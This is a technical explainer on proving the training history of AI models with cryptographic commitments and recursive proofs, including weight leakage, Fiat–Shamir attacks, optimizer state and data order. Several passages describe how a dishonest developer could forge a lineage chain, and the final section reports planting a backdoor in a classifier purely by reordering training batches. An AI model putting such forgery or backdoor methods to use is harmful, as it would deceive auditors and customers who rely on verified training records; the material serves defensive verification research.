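Step 4 needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The prover starts with the last weight, multiplies by $\beta$, adds the weight before it and repeats. Lycklama and colleagues found that this made the whole GPT-2 proof 22% faster to produce than computing every power of $\beta$ separately. The method can also check several commitments at once by giving each a different power of $\alpha$, so a stage proof could link its starting weights, ending weights and dataset with a single opening.

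With KZG, the method added 8%, or a little over five minutes, to a GPT-2 proof that took 66 minutes without it. Verification time rose from 9 to 11 milliseconds. Without a trusted setup, the method added 14% to the proving time, and verification time rose from 8.5 to 35 seconds. An older method, LegoSNARK, added only 4% with KZG but requires a trusted setup. Nobody appears to have tested either method on a model with billions of weights, though the work per weight should stay about the same.

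A homomorphic scheme also helps with the scaling problem. The verifier can multiply the commitment to (8, −20) by 16 to get a commitment to (128, −320). The developer then shows that this and the second commitment differ only in their salts. This requires both commitments to use the same field.

Artemis needs a homomorphic commitment over the field in which the stage proof does its arithmetic, which is a serious restriction for lineage records. KZG and Pedersen commitments use an elliptic-curve group with as many elements as the field. With Solberg's prime, the group would have about two billion elements, few enough for a laptop to break the commitment almost at once. Artemis therefore suits large fields such as VeriLoRA's, not the small ones that newer provers use for speed. A developer might well prove training in a large field and the model's replies in a small one. The simplest way to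 link the two proofs would be to recompute an ordinary hash of the weights file in both, because the hash depends on the file's bytes and not on the field.

### When a commitment wears out

Without a mask or an equivalent, a commitment reveals a little more each time it is used. Someone who learns that $w(3) = -52$ and $w(5) = -92$ can calculate the slope, −20, and recover both of B's weights. A real proof reveals many values at once, so secrecy can fail long before the number of proofs approaches the number of weights. Solberg's system hides nothing, and the paper estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

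Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system in which this problem arises. A provider using FlashProve commits to a model and then proves that a given response came from it. The proofs hide the weights only while the provider keeps replacing the commitment. Lycklama and colleagues explain that FlashProve's designers identified this kind of leak and address it by regenerating the commitment. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, which agrees with Pogorelec's figure if each batch holds 24 requests.

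A commitment can be limited in how many times it can be used before it leaks the weights. Suppose the developer commits to $8 - 20X + r_2X^2 + r_3X^3$ instead of $8 - 20X$, where $r_2$ and $r_3$ are random. Any two values of this polynomial at points other than zero reveal nothing about the weights, because some choice of $r_2$ and $r_3$ fits every possible pair of weights. A third value leaks some information, and a fourth reveals the weights completely. Adding more random terms increases the number of values the developer can safely reveal, but that number is always finite.

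How soon that happens depends on the size of the service. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a time of 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 on one GPU. At that rate, a single GPU would take almost five years to use up a commitment, while a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. Stage proofs are much rarer than replies, but a provider that fine-tuned one secret base for tens of thousands of customers, with a proof for each, would also have to plan for heavy reuse.

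A refresh changes the published commitment but not the weights, so the new commitment no longer matches the one in the lineage record. Without a linking proof, a customer can't tell a refresh from a change of model. A practical arrangement would be to keep one permanent commitment in the record, use it only for links, and attach each temporary commitment to it with a linking proof. The permanent commitment would then need to be opened only a few times a year, or a few hundred times for a very large service.

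Some designs avoid refreshes. Lycklama and colleagues use a new mask for every proof, so their external commitment can serve any number of proofs. Song's system opens parts of the committed weights inside the proof, where the verifier never sees them, and its commitment can also be reused without limit. Its measured proofs of secret weights cover models with up to 4 billion weights, far fewer than FlashProve's 400 billion. Public weights don't need to be hidden, so a plain Merkle root like Solberg's is enough.

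### A hash of the weights or a hash of the history

Of the two hashes that Akgül and colleagues define for a checkpoint, the hash of the weights is a *content digest* and the running hash is a *history digest*:

$$d_t = H(W_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_t = H(h_{t-1}, \text{update}_t, \text{settings}_t).$$

Suppose one developer gets from B to S in a single update, and another gets there in two smaller updates, passing through (0.49, −1.23). Both end with exactly the same weights, so their content digests match, but their history digests differ. Comparing content digests shows whether two files hold the same model, while comparing history digests shows whether two developers recorded the same sequence of updates.

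Confusing the two would leave a gap in the chain. If the supervised proof ends with a history digest, the preference proof cannot easily check its starting weights against that digest, because it would have to take every update from the supervised stage as input and hash them all again. If the preference proof only copies the digest as a label, the developer can start from the unrelated model U and attach S's label to it. A customer who downloads S cannot easily check it against the digest either, because the file contains the weights but not the list of updates.

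A history digest on its own also doesn't show that the history happened, because a developer can hash an invented list of updates as easily as a real one. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint after a failure, a history digest needs a rule about whether the abandoned updates count, while the content digest of the restored checkpoint is the same either way.

Content digests have a limitation too. If a developer trains B, dislikes the result and restores the old weights, the digest returns to its original value and keeps no record of the training. The missing record doesn't affect how the model behaves, but it could matter to an auditor checking whether the developer ever ran a forbidden experiment.

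Each entry in a record can hold both content commitments to the stage's input and output weights, which the proofs check, and a hash of the previous entry, which fixes the order. Git, the version-control program that most software developers use, is similar. It uses one hash to identify a set of files and another that also covers the author, the date and the previous version.

### If someone breaks the scheme

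A customer may want to check a model's descent many years after its training, and by then someone may have broken the cryptography. A large quantum computer could break the binding of KZG and Pedersen commitments, while hash functions would lose some of their safety margin but, as far as anyone knows, remain secure. Razzaq reports Anthropic's view that FlashProve, which relies on hash functions, is secure against quantum computers. Artemis also works with hash-based proof systems, but Lycklama and colleagues' tests always used a Pedersen-type external commitment. A record built that way would still depend on elliptic curves, even if every stage proof relied on hashes.

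Once binding fails, a forger can open an old commitment to S as a commitment to U, and prove a new stage that starts from U. Secrecy is at less risk, because a Pedersen commitment hides its content even from someone with unlimited computing power, and a 32-byte hash is far too short to contain a model. Breaking the hash might still let an outsider confirm a guess about the weights.

To keep the chain usable, the developer has to commit to the same weights again under a sound scheme, and prove the link between the old and new values, before anyone breaks the old scheme. A link proved after the break is worthless, because a forger could then tie the old value to any weights. The new commitment also needs a date that others trust, so they can tell whether it came before the break. For public weights, an outsider who still has the file can do this. For secret weights, only someone who holds both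 the weights and the salt can, so the record can't be renewed once the developer deletes S and P, for example because it is closing.

Re-committing doesn't make the old stage proofs reliable again, because they may depend on the same broken assumption. Producing them again could take months of computing, but registering a dated hash of the complete record takes almost no work. If a public registry shows that a proof existed several years before anyone could have forged it, the proof remains good evidence. A careful developer would register such a hash regularly. They would also publish a file hash and a polynomial commitment for each checkpoint from the start, with a proof that both commit to the same weights, so that a forger would have to break both to substitute another model.

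## Joining stage proofs into a single chain

Suppose the developer publishes one proof for the supervised stage, with commitments to B and S, and another for the preference stage, with commitments to S and P. Neither proof covers the whole way from B to P, but a verifier who accepts both can conclude that P descends from B. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. Each stage proof is a sound proof of knowledge, so only someone who knows suitable weights, data and randomness can produce it.
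2. The commitments are binding.
3. The ending commitment of each stage equals the starting commitment of the next.
4. Both proofs turn the committed numbers into weights in the same way.

By soundness, whoever made the supervised proof knows weights with $W_S = C_1(W_B, D_1, r_1)$, where $C_1$ is the declared procedure, $D_1$ the data and $r_1$ the randomness. Whoever made the preference proof knows weights with $W_P = C_2(W'_S, D_2, r_2)$. The commitments to $W_S$ and $W'_S$ are equal, and binding rules out two different openings, so $W_S = W'_S$. Substituting one equation into the other gives

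$$W_P = C_2(C_1(W_B, D_1, r_1), D_2, r_2).$$

The same step adds the reinforcement stage and any later stage. At the end, the verifier knows that the developer (or, jointly, the companies that ran the stages) could write down a complete path of declared operations from B to the final checkpoint.

A critic can challenge any of the premises. The soundness theorem covers the design, but the software that implements it may accept false claims if a programmer forgets one condition. Open code and a second, independent verifier reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. A failed proof also affects only its own stage, so if the preference proof turns out to be worthless, the verifier still knows that S came from B and that R came from P. The binding property of the commitments can fail years later, so the developer has to renew them before that happens.

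Comparing commitments can reveal a stage that the developer leaves out. Suppose the developer secretly trains S on a rival's outputs to get S\*, and starts preference training from there. The preference proof then contains a commitment to S\*, which doesn't match the earlier commitment to S, so anyone comparing the two can see that the chain is broken.

The easiest premise to overlook is that the committed numbers use the same encoding in adjacent proofs. The whole numbers (8, −20) represent B = (0.5, −1.25) at scale 16, but they represent a different model, (0.25, −0.625), at scale 32. If one proof uses scale 16 and an adjacent proof uses scale 32, the commitments match and both proofs are valid, yet the two stages used different weights. Including the encoding rule in each public statement lets the verifier detect this by comparing the rules as well as the commitments.

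### When the verifier can check every proof

If the developer skips the merge and rounds R directly, the example has four stages: supervised, preference, reinforcement and rounding. A customer can verify the whole chain by checking four proofs, comparing the three commitments where stages meet, and matching the two outer commitments against the public base and the delivered model. If each proof were the size that Akgül and colleagues report for a complete fine-tuning run, the four would total about 16 megabytes and a laptop could check them in less than a second.

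A single stage, however, may contain thousands of updates. In the same system, the proof of one update is 220 kilobytes and takes 7.6 milliseconds to check, so 10,000 separate proofs would total 2.2 gigabytes and take 76 seconds. Folding them into one proof reduces the size to 2.6 megabytes and the checking time to 132 milliseconds. With VeriLoRA, checking 10,000 updates one by one would take five to ten hours. Within a stage, then, it makes sense to use a *recursive proof*, which shows that its maker holds earlier proofs and that they pass the verifier's check.

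A developer may also want recursion for secrecy. The commitments to S and P hide the weights, but four separate proofs still reveal the number of stages and the procedure used in each. If the developer builds two products on S and reuses its commitment, anyone who compares the records learns that the products share an ancestor. A recursive proof can show only that some sequence of approved stages leads from B to the final model.

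Because of that secrecy, a customer who holds only the recursive proof can't tell whether the model went through an approved procedure that researchers later find unsafe. The developer can reduce this problem by having the proof carry a few totals from stage to stage, such as the number of updates so far. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes something similar for pretraining, with proofs that a run has stayed below a legal limit on computing power at every point.

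### Incrementally verifiable computation

The idea of proofs about proofs predates its use in machine learning. In *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, Valiant (2008) imagines a computation that takes humanity many generations. Each generation passes on the current state of the computation and a proof that this state is correct, because the next generation might otherwise abandon the project. The proof has to stay short because no generation has time to recheck all the earlier work.

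Valiant's solution is to merge proofs in pairs. Take the earlier single update from B to S and continue it for three more updates at the same learning rate:

$$(0.50, -1.25) \to (0.48, -1.21) \to (0.462, -1.174) \to (0.446, -1.142) \to (0.431, -1.112)$$

(The last two pairs are rounded.) The developer proceeds as follows.

1. It proves each of the four updates separately.
2. It takes the proofs of the first two updates, which meet at (0.48, −1.21), and makes a new proof that it knows a middle state and two valid proofs, one leading from (0.50, −1.25) to that state and one leading on from there to (0.462, −1.174). The new proof is as short as either of the old ones, which the developer can now delete.
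3. It merges the proofs of the last two updates in the same way.
4. It merges the two results into one proof that covers all four updates.

Each round of merging doubles the number of updates a proof covers, so a million updates need 20 rounds. The developer can stop training at any point. After six updates, for example, it holds one proof for the first four and another for the last two. The verifier checks both proofs and confirms that the second starts where the first ends.

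Merging proofs, like linking them, requires proofs of knowledge. The developer has to show that it *has* valid proofs, not just that they exist, because false statements also have short proofs that would pass verification, though nobody can find them. Valiant compares this to the difference between hearing that a reasonable person is convinced of something and hearing that the person could be convinced of it. Reasonable people can be misled, so the second report is not evidence that the claim is true.

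Proofs can also be joined without a tree, with each proof covering one update and the check of the previous proof. This is simpler, but each proof has to wait for the one before. With a tree, a developer who has finished training can divide the updates among many machines, prove them in parallel and merge the results.

### Proof-carrying data

Valiant's scheme assumes a single computation that moves forward one state at a time, but models often pass between companies, and some derive from two earlier models. *Recursive Composition and Bootstrapping for SNARKs and Proof-Carrying Data* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) studies *proof-carrying data*, a generalization that Chiesa and Tromer had introduced for such cases. In this setting, many parties receive messages, compute on them and send the results on. Each message comes with a short proof that every computation leading to it followed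 a fixed rule.

For a lineage record, the rule could be that a checkpoint is acceptable if it is B itself, or if its maker ran an approved stage on checkpoints that came with valid proofs. Suppose one company runs the supervised stage and sends S to a second company with a proof. The second company checks the proof, runs the preference stage, and makes a new proof that covers both the check and the preference stage. It never sees the first company's training data, and the customer who receives P needs only the latest proof. A company that merges two models can check two incoming proofs instead of one.

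Someone has to decide which stages count as approved. In an example from Bitansky and colleagues, each party may run any program that carries the system administrator's signature. A customer or regulator could sign a list of training procedures in the same way, and developers could then add stages without asking anyone to rewrite the rule.

### Systems that prove training recursively

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, the system mentioned earlier for its slow proofs of an image classifier. Kaizen uses the version without a tree. For each gradient update, the prover makes a sumcheck-based proof that it computed the update correctly, then combines this with the proof from the previous update. After every update, the developer therefore has a commitment to the current weights and a single proof of all the training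 so far, and doesn't need to decide in advance how long to train.

The main difficulty was keeping recursion from taking up most of the prover's work. To prove that an earlier proof passes, the prover has to run the verifier's check inside the new proof, and much of that check involves openings of polynomial commitments. Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed commitments whose openings can be combined, which leaves less to check at each step. In their first preprint, they report generating proofs 43 times faster than with general-purpose recursion, using less than 1/200 of the memory.

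The 10-million-weight classifier was a version of the VGG-11 network, trained on batches of 16 images. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which compares Kaizen with a method that needs less computation but requires a trusted auditor, notes that this version is smaller than the original VGG-11. The first preprint reports that each update took 22 minutes to prove, and that the proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to verify. The published version reduced the proving time to 15 minutes, which is the figure Liang and colleagues cite and the better one to use. At that speed, 10,000 updates would take 104 days to prove, but a customer could check the result in about a tenth of a second.

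*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) does the same for recurrent networks, which read text one element at a time and carry a summary forward. The proof has to follow the gradient back through all of those steps. For a model with 12 million weights that predicts text character by character, proving took 70.1 seconds per update, 8.5 times faster than the recursive method that Li and Fan used for comparison. The final proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to verify. At that rate, proving ten thousand updates would take about eight days. The time per update is much shorter than Kaizen's, but the two networks do different amounts of work per update, so the ratio of the two times means little. Both models are about a thousand times smaller than the largest one that VeriLoRA handles.

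Some newer systems use *accumulation*, often called folding, which combines several claims into one and leaves the full check until the end. Suppose two proofs are valid if the numbers $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both zero. The verifier picks a random $\gamma$ and requires only that $d_1 + \gamma d_2 = 0$. If $d_1 = 6$ and $d_2 = -2$, the combined claim passes only when $\gamma = 3$, which is very unlikely in a large field. Claims that involve products need an extra correction term, but the principle is the same. In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) extended one such scheme so that it can combine any two accumulated claims, not just add one new proof to a running total. This allows proving to run in parallel, which made it up to six times faster. They tested the system on inference, not training.

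Folding makes proofs faster to verify but doesn't make them faster to produce. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a system for training a shared model across many parties, folds the steps of a recurrent network into a 1.4-kilobyte proof that takes 7.9 milliseconds to check. Generating the proof took 59 seconds for 64 steps and about 210 seconds for 256. After a fixed start-up time of 8.6 seconds, each step adds about 0.8 seconds, regardless of how many came before.

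### How errors add up

Every proof has a tiny chance of passing although its statement is false, and a long chain contains many proofs. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. A million is a little less than $2^{20}$, so if each of a million proofs fails with probability $2^{-100}$, the chance of any failure is at most

$$2^{20} \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-80},$$

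or about one in $10^{24}$. This holds even if the failures are connected. For four stage proofs the bound is $2^{-98}$.

A cheating developer can improve its odds by retrying. When the developer derives the verifier's random choices from a hash, it can test a false proof in private and, if it fails, change something and hash again. With $2^{50}$ attempts at a single false update, the chance of success rises to as much as $2^{-50}$. That is still negligible but far larger than $2^{-80}$, so the number of attempts a well-funded attacker can make matters more than the length of the chain.

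This arithmetic applies when the verifier checks every proof. With recursion, the verifier checks only the last proof and must reason backwards from it. If that proof is valid, its maker knows the proofs beneath it, and therefore the proofs beneath those, and so on down to the updates. In a formal security argument, an imaginary program called an *extractor* recovers the hidden proofs from the prover at each level. Extraction takes longer than proving, and the extra time multiplies from level to level.

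Valiant's own bound shows how bad this gets. If the basic proofs withstand attackers with running time $K'$, then a tree with $i$ levels provably withstands those with running time up to

$$\frac{2\varepsilon K'}{(4k^{c})^{i}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's chance of success, $k$ is the length of a proof and $c$ describes how slow the extractor is. As an illustration, take $k = 128$, $c = 1$ and the 20 levels that a million updates need. The denominator is $512^{20} = 2^{180}$. Even if the basic proofs withstand $2^{128}$ steps of work, the bound allows the attacker less than a single step, so it guarantees nothing. Nobody has shown that deep trees are actually easy to attack, only that this argument can't rule it out.

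One solution is to keep the tree shallow. Bitansky and colleagues prove that any suitable proof of knowledge remains secure through a constant number of levels, and that a shallow tree can represent a long path. Merging 100 proofs at a time instead of two would cover a million updates in three levels. If each level multiplied the loss by the same factor of 512, the total loss would be $2^{27}$, which leaves a comfortable margin.

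A more recent result suggests that recursive proofs may be safer in practice than the old bounds imply. *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (Chiesa, Guan et al., 2023) observes that engineers assume a recursive proof is as secure as the proofs inside it, although earlier analyses found a huge gap between the two. The paper proves that the assumption is right for an idealized version of recursion with hash-based proofs. Its *straightline* extractor works from the list of hashes that the prover computed and never reruns the prover, so its computation doesn't multiply in the same way.

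The security proof idealizes the hash as a perfectly random function that anyone can query but that has no description. But a recursive proof must specify how the hash is computed, because it proves a statement about the verifier's check, which includes hashing. Valiant had already noted that the usual security arguments fail at this point.

### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

The *Fiat–Shamir* method replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash, and nearly every proof that third parties can check later depends on it. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to prove a false statement in a system that is secure with a live verifier, once a hash replaces the verifier's choices. Kaizen proves single updates with a system from the same broad family, known as GKR.

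Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* explains the idea with a simplified system in which a false claim about a program passes if the program's true output equals the verifier's random *challenge*. This weakness is harmless with a live verifier, because the prover can't predict a random 256-bit number. Deriving the challenge by hashing the program, its inputs and the prover's commitment seems safe too, because an attacker who learns the challenge and then edits the program to output it gets a new challenge.

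The attacker gets around this by writing a program that computes the hash itself and outputs its own challenge, so nobody has to know the value beforehand. The attacker also makes one output impossible (the word "BANANAS", in the blog's example) and claims that the program produced it. Since the true output equals the challenge, the false proof passes. The attack on the real system is more complicated but uses the same trick.

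A recursive system can't block the attack by banning programs that compute the hash, because every recursive proof has to recompute the challenges of the proofs inside it. But the attack also needs a program built for the purpose, and a lineage verifier who accepts only a short list of public, reviewed procedures gives an attacker little opportunity to introduce one. Procedures that run code of the developer's choosing are riskier. In reinforcement learning, for example, the program that scores the model's attempts may be thousands of lines long, and the developer usually writes it.

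The security writer Bruce Schneier comments in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result is exciting in theory, but he doesn't see it leading to practical attacks because it works only in such contrived situations. That seems a fair assessment for reviewed procedures. Still, a forged proof deep inside a recursive one would be hard to discover, since the outer proof would correctly show that the forged proof had passed verification. A developer can archive the separate stage proofs so that an auditor can examine them if someone finds a flaw.

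A more ordinary mistake is to leave something out of the hash. Cryptography Engineering mentions a class of attacks in which the hash doesn't cover the statement, so an attacker can swap the statement afterwards. In a chain, the dangerous omission would be the starting commitment, because a developer who could choose it after computing the challenges might be able to fit a false proof to the public commitment to B. The hash should therefore cover the procedure, the encoding rule and both commitments.

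### Runs that the developer leaves out

Suppose the developer fine-tunes B twenty times, with different seeds, data and learning rates, and keeps the model it likes best as S. It proves that run, links the proof to the rest of the chain and deletes the other nineteen models. All four premises hold, and the verifier rightly concludes that S descends from B. The record contains no trace of the other runs, because the premises imply only that the developer knows a declared path and don't rule out that it took others.

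Developers normally try many settings, which affects how much a customer should trust their test scores. If all twenty models are equally good and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about one point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A fresh test after the developer has committed to S, as in Liang and colleagues' system, corrects this no matter how many models the developer discarded.

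Fresh tests help less when the developer selects for something that the auditor doesn't think to measure, such as a bias against one group of loan applicants. Tan and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 random seeds showed how much freedom selection alone can give a cheater, and a developer who can also vary the data has more.

Publishing the plan beforehand narrows that room. Besides the commitments and the procedure that Akgül and colleagues would put in a public registry, the developer would register the number of runs it intends to make and the rule for choosing among them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a registration of this kind for pretraining, in which the trainer publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the initial weights:

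$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{data}) \,\|\, \text{root}(W_{\text{start}})\big).$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the trainer joins the values end to end before hashing. The trainer would then prove that the run started from these values. The system is a proposal, and a working prototype is estimated to take about three years.

A dated plan prevents the developer from revising its stated intentions after seeing the results. If it registered one run with a particular dataset, it can't later present a different run as the one it intended. If it registered twenty runs and reported results for only one, a reader can ask about the other nineteen. And if the seed comes from a public source of randomness after registration, the developer can't try the exact run in private first and register it only if it goes well.

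A developer can still rehearse approximately, by trying out datasets and learning rates with its own seeds and registering the combination that worked best. It can also register twenty plans under different company names and later reveal only one. A registry can make the second trick harder by checking who registers and publishing how many plans each developer has open. Unregistered rehearsals leave nothing for a cryptographic proof to refer to, so catching them requires observing the computers themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that an auditor install devices that record hashes of the traffic between a cluster's machines, mainly to stop the developer from claiming computations that never took place. The same devices could reveal extra training runs, but only on clusters the auditor knows about.

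## What passes between stages besides the weights

The rule for joining two proofs checks only that the second stage starts from the weights the first stage ended with. That is enough if the second stage uses nothing else from earlier training, but it often uses more. A resumed run depends on the optimizer's saved state, and preference training compares the new model with an older one. Unless the record fixes these inputs too, a developer can change them and still publish a chain of valid proofs.

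### Resuming a run

*Training state* is everything besides the weights that the next update depends on. Most developers train language models with the optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or with a variant of it. For every weight, Adam stores two moving averages, called *moments*: $m$ averages the gradient and $v$ averages its square. With gradient $g_t$ at update $t$, the rule is

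$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both moments start at zero, so their early values are too small, and dividing by $1-\beta^t$ corrects for this.

With Adam's usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a weight that has received 100 gradients of +1 in a row has an $m$ of almost exactly 1 and a corrected $v$ of 1. The next batch gives a gradient of −1. If the developer has kept the optimizer state, $m$ becomes $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and the weight moves by $-0.8\eta$. If the developer has reloaded only the weights and restarted Adam, $m$ is −0.1, the correction divides it by 0.1, and the weight moves by $+\eta$. The same weights and batch therefore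 produce updates in opposite directions. If the gradient stays at −1, the run with the old state lowers the weight for six updates before it starts raising it, and the two runs end up about $18\eta$ apart.

The step count $t$ also matters. If a program zeroes the moments but leaves the counter at 100,000, the bias correction has almost no effect, and the same gradient moves the weight by $3.16\eta$, the largest step Kingma and Ba's bound allows.

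*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows the effect on a small language model. When one checkpoint was trained for another 2,500 updates, runs that kept the old optimizer state finished slightly worse than runs that started with a fresh one. The fresh runs also got a new learning-rate schedule, so the moments may not explain the whole difference. In a second comparison, which bears more directly on lineage, the checkpoint's weights were rewritten in a different form that computes the same function, and training continued. With a fresh optimizer, the rewritten model's final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 0.277 higher than the original's. With the old moments, transformed to match the new weights, the gap was 0.058. Two checkpoints that give identical answers can therefore still train differently, and a stage that re-encodes the weights has to declare what it does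 to the moments.

A dishonest developer could go further and invent the state. Suppose a proof of one Adam update fixes S = (0.48, −1.21) as the starting weights but lets the prover choose the moments. With a learning rate of 0.001, the developer picks them so that the corrected $v$ is 1 and the corrected $m$ is (−2520, −3210). One perfectly correct update then turns S into the unrelated model U = (3.00, 2.00). The stage statement therefore has to include the state:

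$$(W_{\text{end}}, s_{\text{end}}) = C(W_{\text{start}}, s_{\text{start}}, \text{data}, \text{rand}).$$

Either the commitment to $s_{\text{start}}$ equals the previous proof's commitment to $s_{\text{end}}$, or $C$ itself sets $s_{\text{start}}$ to a fixed value such as zero.

Existing designs provide most of what is needed. Akgül and colleagues commit to both moments and prove how each update changes them, but their formal statement requires only that suitable moments exist, so the declared procedure should also require that they start at zero. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks outsourced training by re-running parts of it, commits to the weights and the optimizer state together, and each segment starts by construction where the previous one ended. It leaves attacks on the optimizer state itself out of scope. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also binds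 the optimizer state into the record of every update.

### Starting the optimizer afresh

The simplest way to handle optimizer state between stages is to reset it to zero. Because that starting value is public, nobody has to commit to it, and as far as the optimizer is concerned, comparing weight commitments is enough to link the stages.

Resetting the optimizer state is also normal practice. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), a recipe for continuing pretraining on another 300 billion tokens, reports a negligible difference in accuracy between loading the old state and starting afresh. The old state can also stop fitting the model, as in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026), where the model gains layers as it trains. The new layers have no moments, and the old layers' moments were accumulated in a shallower network, so the procedure resets the optimizer at every growth step. A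 developer may also change optimizers. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), final performance depended on which optimizer each stage used and hardly at all on whether the stages used the same one, although using the same one reduced forgetting of the pretraining data.

Some resets happen in the middle of a stage. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) studies training with optimizer moments stored at low precision, where the values tend to go stale. It finds that periodic resets combined with a suitable rounding method lower the final loss.

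A reset is legitimate if the procedure $C$ specifies when it happens. A developer who can decide during the run when to reset can choose, at every update, between a step of $-0.8\eta$ and one of $+\eta$, and so can steer the model. If a crash destroys the saved state, the developer should end the stage there and declare a new one that begins with a reset. An undeclared reset would probably not change accuracy, but the proof would fail because it covers the exact weights.

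The record also has to list anything else the developer resets. In the experiments in *What Survives the Reset* (2026), the second stage started with a fresh optimizer and schedule, a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), new token embeddings and a new output layer. The embeddings and output layer are weights, so replacing them changes the checkpoint and needs its own entry, with the seed that generated the new values.

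### What a segment boundary must fix

A developer who proves a long stage in segments can't reset at every boundary without changing the training. Each boundary then needs commitments to

- the weights, at the precision the optimizer works with;
- both moments and the step count;
- the learning-rate schedule and the run's position in it;
- the order of the data and the position in that order;
- the state of every random number generator;
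- the precision settings, including any scaling of the loss.

Most of the data passed along with the weights is optimizer state. *FastPersist* (2024) gives typical sizes of 2 bytes per weight for the model and 12 for Adam's state. Those 12 bytes normally hold the two moments and a more precise copy of the weight. For a model the size of the largest K2-Horizon, the optimizer state would take up about 4.5 terabytes, in addition to the 758 gigabytes of weights. At the hashing speed estimated earlier, proving the hash of a 13-billion-weight model would take a little over two hours with the optimizer state and 20 minutes without it.

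The higher-precision copy of the weights is easy to overlook, but it can hold several updates' worth of change that is missing from the released file. This is because neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, are about 0.002 apart near 0.48. A new stage usually starts from the released file, but a new segment has to start from the higher-precision copy. The encoding rule should specify which of the two a commitment covers.

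The learning rate often falls during training along half a cosine wave, from its maximum to nearly zero. If a run stops halfway and restarts the schedule from the beginning, it resumes at twice the proper learning rate. The commitment should include the planned number of updates as well as the current position, because update 5,000 is halfway through a schedule of 10,000 updates but only a quarter of the way through one of 20,000.

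Recording the position in the data can take more than one number, because loaders read ahead and keep text in buffers. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), which describes a system for saving large training runs, mentions a loader with four worker processes and about a gigabyte of state. If the loader is deterministic, the developer can leave the buffers out and rebuild them from the position. The number of updates can also differ from the number of batches. *CropCop* (2026) documents a plant-disease classifier trained in sessions of limited length, with a saved state that covers nearly everything listed above. The training program skipped ten updates and correctly left the optimizer's state unchanged each time. A proof that assumed one update per batch would have failed on this honest run.

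Random seeds cause the most confusion, because a program may use several random number generators. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the declared seed controlled the initial weights and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) but not the shuffling, so three runs with "different seeds" all trained on the data in the same order. Saving the state of every generator may still not be enough to repeat a run. *GeneSpeak-FP* (2026) reports a checkpoint with the states of four generators, but states that the run can't be repeated bit for bit, because part of the sampling depended on values that the runtime managed and the GPU could use non-deterministic algorithms. A procedure defined in fixed-point arithmetic, with every rounding declared, removes the GPU's non-determinism if the developer trains in that arithmetic, but repeating the sampling still requires a complete list of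 seeds.

### Who chooses the order of the data

The same examples in a different order produce different weights. Take a weight at 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and two batches with the losses $\frac12(w-1)^2$ and $\frac12(w+1)^2$, which pull it towards 1 and −1. In this order the weight goes to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the opposite order it ends at +0.01. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the general result for $N$ updates of plain gradient descent as

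$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla\nabla L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1) + \dots$$

Changing the order changes the double sum but not the first sum. Each term in the double sum is small, but 1,000 updates produce about half a million of them.

Shuffling the training data honestly does little harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the data order across several copies of a 300-million-weight model gave a standard deviation of 0.0072 in the loss, nearly as much as changing the initial weights too (0.0082). Fine-tuning results can vary more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.2) across five seeds on its least stable test. A developer who reported the best of five seeds on that test could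 expect to score about five points above the average by luck.

A developer who designs the order can do far more. Shumailov and colleagues cut an image classifier's accuracy by 11 to 12 points just by rearranging whole batches. Doing the same to a text classifier had little effect, but regrouping the examples into different batches cut its accuracy by up to 34 points. They also planted a backdoor in an image classifier without altering any data, by filling batches with genuine examples whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. A proof that every example came from the approved dataset would not stop such attacks, though it's unclear how well they would work on a language model, because these were small classifiers and the results for text were mixed.

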